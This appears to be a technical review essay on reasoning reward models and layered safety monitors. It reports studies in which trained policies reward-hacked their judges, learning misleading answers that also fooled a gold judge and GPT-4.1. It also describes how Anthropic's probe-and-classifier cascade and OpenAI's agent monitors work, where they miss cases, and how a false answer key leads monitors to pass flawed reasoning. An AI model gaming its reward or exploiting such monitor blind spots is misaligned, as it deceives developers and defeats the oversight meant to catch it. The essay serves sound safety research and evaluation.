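Reasoning reward models became common in 2025. Their developers mostly train them by rewarding the judge for reaching the right verdict and leaving it to learn how to reason. The methods differ in where the reasoning comes from.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a judge model to copy high-quality reasoning, then rewards it for correct verdicts. The resulting models beat much larger ones, including GPT-4o, by up to 4.9% on average across three reward-model benchmarks. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips the copying step and starts from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. It gives them +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise.

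In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to serve as the reward model for a policy, using that policy's own answers. They collected maths answers from the policy, Qwen3 1.7B, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one correct or incorrect. They then trained a Qwen3 32B judge on 18,774 of these examples, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label. Afterwards, the judge was 10 points more accurate on new answers from the same policy.

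These gains fit the earlier finding that thinking mode makes judges more accurate. They don't show that a policy learns more from a reasoning judge. Testing that would require training some policies with reasoning judges and others with non-reasoning judges.

### Training against a gold judge

Yixin Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This is not the Liu of *JudgeMoE*.) Open-ended requests have no answer key, so to check policies throughout training they used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth.

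The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The verdict-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score alone. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its score. They then went through a round of reinforcement learning with this reward, where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's:

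reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A judge lost about 0.01 of the reward for missing by one point and all of it for giving a 0 instead of a 9. An invalid score received a reward of −1. This round mostly fixed the format, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The mean of each judge's score distribution then served as the reward for training policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

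All the verdict-only judges led to reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages the policy from drifting too far from the original model, and none prevented the fall.

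With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps. Policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak score than those trained with the verdict-only judge of the same size, but their scores also declined afterwards.

The training rewards looked almost the same in all these runs. A developer without a gold judge would have seen near-perfect scores whether the policy was improving or not.

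### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues also trained several variants to find out which factors mattered. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences in score more than small ones. An alpha of 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during policy training |
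|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict-only | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, verdict-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's traces | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, copied traces averaging 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, copied traces averaging 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but mostly below the long-trace judge |
| 8B, copied traces averaging 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
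| 4B, copied long traces | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement on the fixed answers but failed as a training reward. Gold scores kept rising with the 4B reasoning judge, although its agreement was almost 4 points lower. Choosing the reward model by agreement would therefore have selected the wrong judge.

The gold judge wrote the rubrics, with separate criteria for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but did not make the trained judge any harder to exploit.

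Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. The 8B judge without the gold judge's traces learned to reason from rewards for correct scores, much as in *Reward Reasoning Model*. The policies it trained failed like those trained by the verdict-only judges. The 8B judge that copied medium-length traces trained better policies, although its agreement was the same, at 86.0.

Longer traces improved both agreement and training. The comparison is imperfect because the judge with the shortest traces learned from about 125,000 examples, while the other two learned from about 165,000. The smaller training set seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between falling and rising gold scores.

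The pattern also held for judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one. After training, the verdict-only judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of comparisons, and the reasoning judge agreed with it on 94.8%. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept getting high scores from the gold judge.

### High scores for misleading answers

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. They found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked, so the rising gold scores did not mean that the answers had improved. The policy used the same strategy consistently, and probably learned it when the gold scores rose sharply late in training.

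The gold judge's prompt already included a warning that answers might be crafted to win a high score, and an instruction to rate such answers very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 was the judge on Arena-Hard V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again with misleading answers. The policies based on the other two models didn't score as well.

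Both kinds of judge allowed reward hacking, but the gold judge failed to detect it only in policies trained with reasoning judges. That failure is arguably more dangerous, because developers often use a second, stronger judge to check a policy, and these policies passed that check.

The reasoning judges may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by training on its reasoning. A policy that learned to fool them would then also fool the gold judge. This would explain why the gold judge gave poor ratings to policies trained with reasoning judges that had not learned from its traces. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also misled, and the judges weren't trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning.

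Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that even near-empty answers can win approval from reward models, and that asking for reasoning did not reliably prevent this.

### A study that favours verdict-only judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got nearly the opposite result for creative writing. Their gold judge was a Qwen3 32B model that gave verdicts without reasoning. They trained it on pairs of stories from Reddit, and it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. It then labelled pairs of stories for smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

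The researchers trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge compared the policies' stories throughout, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons on the usual scale. In five of the eight settings, the lead was larger than chance in the comparisons would explain. Policies trained with thinking judges also fell further from their peak, by an average of 130 points,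 compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

Training the judge more could make the resulting policy worse. One thinking judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy. In another comparison, a policy trained with a thinking judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501, while a policy trained with the same judge before any specialised training ended at 542.

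Raychev and colleagues' results may conflict with those of Liu and colleagues largely because the two studies used different gold judges. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge for the stories wrote no reasoning for the thinking judges to copy, so the thinking judges learned only from rewards for correct verdicts. Roughly the same method also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the small judges trained most like the gold judge did best, so the results may partly reflect resemblance to the gold judge instead of resistance to hacking. Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility, that their verdict-only judges and gold judge share preferences from the original Qwen3 models.

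The verdict-only advantage is also hard to confirm outside the gold judge's ratings. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it picked the verdict-only story in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Highly rated policies could also write repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

### Rewards checked against known answers

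Another judge's opinion is a weak test of whether rewards improved a policy. Maths problems with known answers are a better test, because a persuasive wrong answer is still marked wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B with various reward models, none of which saw the correct answers, and tested it on five maths competitions.

| Reward model | Size | Reasons first? | Policy's average maths score (%) |
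|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | – | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, one number | 8B | No | 36.0 |
| AceMath, one number | 7B | No | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 8B | Yes | 35.7 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 1.7B | Yes | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS, prompted | 120B | Yes | 41.3 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 32B | Yes | 41.9 |
| Qwen3, trained as a reward model | 32B | Yes | 43.4 |

The best reasoning reward model beat the best one-number model by 7.3 points, but it was more than four times as large. The 1.7B row is more informative because it shows a reasoning judge no bigger than the policy beating one-number models with four times as many parameters. Llama's poor result shows that asking a model to reason isn't enough if it reasons badly about maths.

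This comparison doesn't include a language model that gives only a verdict. The closest evidence comes from a separate test in which the reward models could see the correct answer. The policy reached 37.7% when trained with a 1.5B verifier that checks whether two answers match without reasoning first, and 40.7% with the 1.7B Qwen3 judge, which reasoned first. The two reward models had different training, so reasoning may not account for the full 3-point difference.

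Benchmarks were also a poor guide to how much a reward model would improve the policy. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best publicly available model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, yet it improved the policy by less than a point. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained versions of the 32B judge on answers from other models. These versions got better at judging those models' answers, but the policies trained with them scored 40.4% and 41.1%, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained with a judge that lacked this training. It therefore helps to test a reward model on answers from the policy it will train, and probably to repeat the test as the policy changes.

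Small weaknesses in a reward model can also make the trained policy much worse. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 4B on advanced problems with answers such as equations and matrices. The 1.5B verifier was right in 82.7% of difficult checks, but training with it lowered the policy's average score across maths and science tests from 13.3% to 9.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was right in 95.2% of the same checks, and training with it raised the average to 31.8%.

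### The cost of reasoning rewards

A reasoning judge may generate almost as much text as the policy, because it reasons about every answer the policy produces. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours.

A reasoning judge also takes more compute to train. Based on the reported training times, a verdict-only judge took roughly 80 to 160 GPU-hours and a reasoning judge took 800 to 1,500, mostly for its round of reinforcement learning. That is still far less than the 3,840 GPU-hours used to run the judge while training one policy.

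Comparing answers in pairs takes longer than scoring them one at a time. With eight answers per prompt, a judge has to give 8 scores or compare 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with comparisons took about six times as long, so they limited those experiments.

The additional judgments can be worth making. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a policy on ordinary chat requests, its win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts was 5.3% when the judge scored responses separately, 8.5% when it compared them in pairs and 10.1% when it compared them in groups of three. On the other two tests, groups of three did no better than pairs.

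A reasoning reward model can add only a modest delay if the judging runs alongside the training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a training run took 8.2 hours with a reward model that outputs a single number and 10.5 hours with one that reasons. Comparing every pair of answers, with eight votes on each pair, raised the time to 15.2 hours. Counting wins against fixed reference answers, also with eight votes, reduced it to 11.8 hours and produced a better policy. These times understate the additional computation because eight GPUs ran copies of the reward model in parallel.

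Another way to use fewer tokens is to reason only about doubtful cases. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single model that either gives its verdict in the first token or reasons first, depending on its confidence. It averaged 84.3 on reward-model benchmarks and used 22.5% fewer tokens. But benchmark scores can't rule out that a policy in training might learn to write answers that win a confident quick verdict and so never reach the reasoning stage.

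## How deployed safety classifiers and monitors combine quick verdicts with reasoning

A service that handles millions of messages can't afford long reasoning about each one, and nearly all of them are harmless anyway. Developers therefore divide the work much as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* does, but usually between separate models instead of two modes of one model. A cheap classifier scores everything, and a slower model or a person examines whatever scores high. Anthropic and OpenAI have described three rather different systems:

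| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | OpenAI's monitor for coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The conversation, including the answer so far | A written policy and the content to check | An agent's tool use and reasoning |
| What it produces | A score | Reasoning, then a label | Suspicious cases for people to review |
| Reasons first? | No | Yes | Yes |
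| When it runs | While the model writes | During or after the answer | After the session |
| What follows a flag | The answer stops | OpenAI blocks the output or chooses another response | Safety and security teams look into it |

### A score after every token

Constitutional Classifiers stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a linear probe, which reads the internal numbers that Sonnet computes anyway as it writes. After each token, the probe calculates:

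P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of Sonnet's internal numbers, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is the same function as in the reward-model training loss. The probe writes no text, so it has no output format to follow and leaves no rationale to read. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, a probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

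The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score later. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, and use a similar running average in deployment, so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer.

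If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores as log-odds:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives an exchange an 80% chance of being harmful and the second classifier gives it 10%, the log-odds are 1.39 and −2.20. The combined score is −0.23, or about a 44% chance of harm. A low score from the second classifier can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but less easily a very high one.

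Anthropic tested the system on a month of real Sonnet traffic without letting it affect users. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second classifier, and the system ultimately flagged 50. Even if all 50 were harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the 1% rate in Chegini and colleagues' tests.

The share of harmful exchanges that the system catches is unknown, because nobody knows how many there were. Cunningham and colleagues instead paid people to attack the system and three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

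| System | Computation (rebuilt older system = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

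The last system had the fewest breaches per attempt, but it had only one breach, and a second would have given it a higher rate than both of the designs above it. It also refused slightly more traffic than they did. The saving in computation is much clearer. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, so if the rebuilt version added about the same, the last system adds a little under 1%.

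Another test used about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information. About 1.4% succeeded against a probe working alone, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. An attempt can also fail because the answer is too vague to be useful, so the success rate doesn't measure the share of harmful answers the probe caught. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

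The probe and the fine-tuned classifier tended to make different mistakes. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or averaging two fine-tuned classifiers. Chegini and colleagues got a similar benefit from averaging scores produced with reasoning and scores produced without it. The benefit may therefore come from combining different kinds of judge, whether or not one of them reasons.

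### Reasoning from a written policy

A probe learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so changing the rules means retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a written policy along with the content to be judged, and reason about how the policy applies before giving a label. Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort and can enforce an output schema. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a documentation page from the company Mozilla.ai, describes a simpler option, a short instruction telling the model to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". This applies the format only after the reasoning, which did the least harm to accuracy in the problem-solving experiments.

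OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the models several policies at once and counts a response as correct only if every label is right:

| Model | All labels correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety training | 32.1 |

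These scores make the models look less accurate on individual labels than they are. With five policies, a model that got each label right 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

On ToxicChat, which Chegini and colleagues also used, the two safeguard models have F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking's 81.0%. An F1 score doesn't show how many harmful prompts a monitor misses. A monitor with a score of about 80% could catch 95% of harmful prompts with 69% of its flags correct, or catch 69% with 95% of its flags correct. A developer choosing a first-stage filter would want the monitor that catches more, and one who blocks users automatically would probably want the one with fewer false flags.

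OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The main advantage of reasoning here is therefore flexibility. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model suits new or changing harms, subtle subjects and cases where developers have few examples, as long as they can tolerate some delay.

OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, checks images and the output of Sora 2, its video generator, step by step and blocks unsafe content in real time. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Sometimes it runs in the background after the user has the answer, which avoids a delay but means that OpenAI can act only afterwards. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation.

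The biology filter has an easier task than Anthropic's probe because it only has to recognise the subject. It should therefore miss little, but it also sends many harmless exchanges, such as biology homework, to the second stage. The probe tries to detect harm directly, so it sends fewer exchanges to the second stage but is more likely to miss a dangerous one.

### Reviewing an agent's finished session

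OpenAI monitors its own coding agents with a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the monitor runs at maximum reasoning effort and reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. It can read the whole session before deciding, but it can't prevent anything the agent did during it.

OpenAI said that this monitor flagged everything its employees had reported independently, plus other cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the monitor's recall was 100%. For example, if agents misbehaved in 50 sessions and employees noticed 5, a monitor that caught those 5 and 20 others would fit OpenAI's description but would have missed half of the sessions.

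By October 2026 OpenAI was using more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers them from 0 to 3: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Like Anthropic, OpenAI puts probes first. It tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only what somebody noticed.

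A monitor also has to be running where the misbehaviour happens. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test monitors' coverage separately from their ability to detect a rogue agent. If misbehaviour is spread evenly across sessions, a monitor with 90% recall that covers half of them catches at most 45% of it.

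### The arithmetic of two stages

In a two-stage system, the first classifier scores every output and sends those above a threshold to the second stage. The second stage clears some of them and confirms the rest, and the service then blocks the confirmed ones or passes them to a person. Nobody looks again at an output that the first stage let through. The overall recall is therefore:

recall = share of harmful cases that the first stage passes on × share of those that the second stage confirms

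In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs are harmful. Suppose the second stage confirms 90% of the harmful outputs it sees and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. A selective first stage passes on 800 harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones, while a less selective one passes on 950 harmful outputs and 20% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Outputs the second stage reads | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms |
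|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 100,000 | 900 | 1,980 |
| Selective first stage | 5,750 | 720 | 99 |
| Generous first stage | 20,750 | 855 | 396 |
| Selective first stage, perfect second stage | 5,750 | 800 | 0 |

If the first stage misses 200 of 1,000 harmful outputs, even a perfect second stage can catch only the other 800. Lowering the first stage's threshold helps more than extra reasoning could, but it creates more false alarms and more outputs to read. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly set the first threshold of their two-classifier system low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks, and OpenAI describes its first-stage classifiers as "high-recall".

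The table assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. If both tend to miss the same harmful outputs, the first stage lets through fewer that the second would have caught. In the extreme case, the 100 outputs that the second stage would miss are all among the 200 that the first stage lets through, and the selective system catches 800 instead of 720. Shared mistakes on harmless outputs increase the number of false alarms.

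The first stage also accounts for most of the cost unless it is very cheap. In Anthropic's system with two classifiers in sequence, the first cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, then for every 100 exchanges the first stage costs 100 units and the second costs 10 × 3 = 30, so the first stage takes more than three quarters of the total. This explains why replacing the first classifier with a nearly free probe saved so much.

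Reasoning may also work better in a second stage than in a monitor that works alone. Reasoning hurt recall most when the threshold allowed very few false alarms, but a second stage can have a higher false-alarm rate because it checks fewer harmless outputs. Suppose the service tolerates false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs, or 990 of them, and the selective first stage passes on only 4,950 harmless outputs. The second stage can then wrongly flag 20% of those and stay within the limit. Even the 15.3% false-alarm rate of Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned reasoning classifier might be acceptable. The rate would probably be higher in a second stage, since the harmless outputs that reach it already looked suspicious, but a developer could easily test this on a sample of escalated cases.

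### Does more effort make a better monitor?

OpenAI runs its coding-agent monitor at maximum reasoning effort, presumably because it expects a benefit, but that choice doesn't show that there is one. OpenAI does compare effort levels for gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions in 14 languages. The larger model's average rose from 78.1% at low effort to 79.9% at medium and 80.9% at high, and the smaller model's rose from 72.2% to 75.6% and 76.8%. Most of each gain came between low and medium effort. However, OpenAI warns that the test does not directly measure how well the models classify content under a policy.

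The classification results instead suggest that training for the task helps. On the multi-policy test, the larger safeguard model beat the gpt-oss model it is based on by 13.8 points, although both are reasoning models, and beat GPT-5 Thinking by 3.1 points. This fits the earlier finding that a rubric helped judges more than thinking did on safety questions.

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor OpenAI tests the same classifier with and without reasoning, or with a free and a forced label. A probe and a reasoning model also differ in size, training and inputs, so comparing their published scores wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The success of a one-word or one-number classifier in production therefore doesn't show that reasoning would have made it worse, nor does the use of reasoning monitors show that a quick verdict would have missed more. The controlled experiments by Jayarao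 and colleagues and by Chegini and colleagues are better evidence of how reasoning affects accuracy, even though they used smaller models.

### Right answers with wrong arguments

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is most useful when the result looks fine but the way the agent got there does not. Suppose the bakery solution had included the steps 168 − 94 = 84 and 84 ÷ 2 = 37. Both steps are wrong but the final answer is right, so a monitor that only compares the answer with a key would pass the solution.

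In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors notice such errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step.

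Eight monitors read the solutions and reported in JSON whether there was an error, where it first occurred and how confident they were. Sometimes they also saw the correct answer, with a warning that a solution can reach that answer through flawed reasoning. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%.

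Without the answer, the monitors averaged 63.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the flawed solutions, but only because it flagged nearly everything. The best of the eight monitors, Claude Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of the flawed solutions and 3.9% of the sound ones, a false-positive rate well above what a busy service could accept.

Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their average score to 79.6%, but nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by about 30 points. On the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, recall fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few solutions, that drop could be chance, but there was no sign of a gain. A program that only compared final answers would score 88.8% on this test, higher than the monitors' average, but it would catch none of those 24.

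Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same and changed the answer that the monitors were told was correct. When seven of the monitors were given a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the key, their flag rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact false step without a key. Given the false key, it passed the same solution in 55% of those cases, compared with 1% when given the true key. The false key also affected the strongest monitors. Fable 5's flag rate on these solutions fell from 83% with no key to 19% with the false one.

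Conversely, when the monitors were given a wrong answer key, they flagged 58 percentage points more of the sound solutions. In 83% of the new flags, they identified a step in the middle of the argument as the error, instead of the final answer. A person reading those reports would see a specific objection to a correct step and no hint that the key had prompted it, much like the rationales that never mentioned the labels that had influenced a judge's verdict.

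Trusting an answer key is reasonable if the key is reliable. But Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and considered the reference answers to 16 of them wrong or physically defective, so a benchmark can mislead a monitor without anyone intending it.

The 24 hidden errors are weaker evidence about dangerous agents because they were ordinary mistakes, and only two seriously undermined the argument for the answer. In one of those, a model was asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute adds mass to the bridge. It reasoned that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity, and its answer was right only because the frequency falls too. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. The monitors returned the same JSON fields with and without the key, so the experiment did not test whether that format affected them.

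The practical lesson for developers is to test a monitor both with and without the answer, and to count separately the cases where the answer doesn't reveal misbehavior. A test of coding agents, for example, could hide whether the agent's program passed its tests. If recall drops sharply without that information, the monitor was mostly checking the result.
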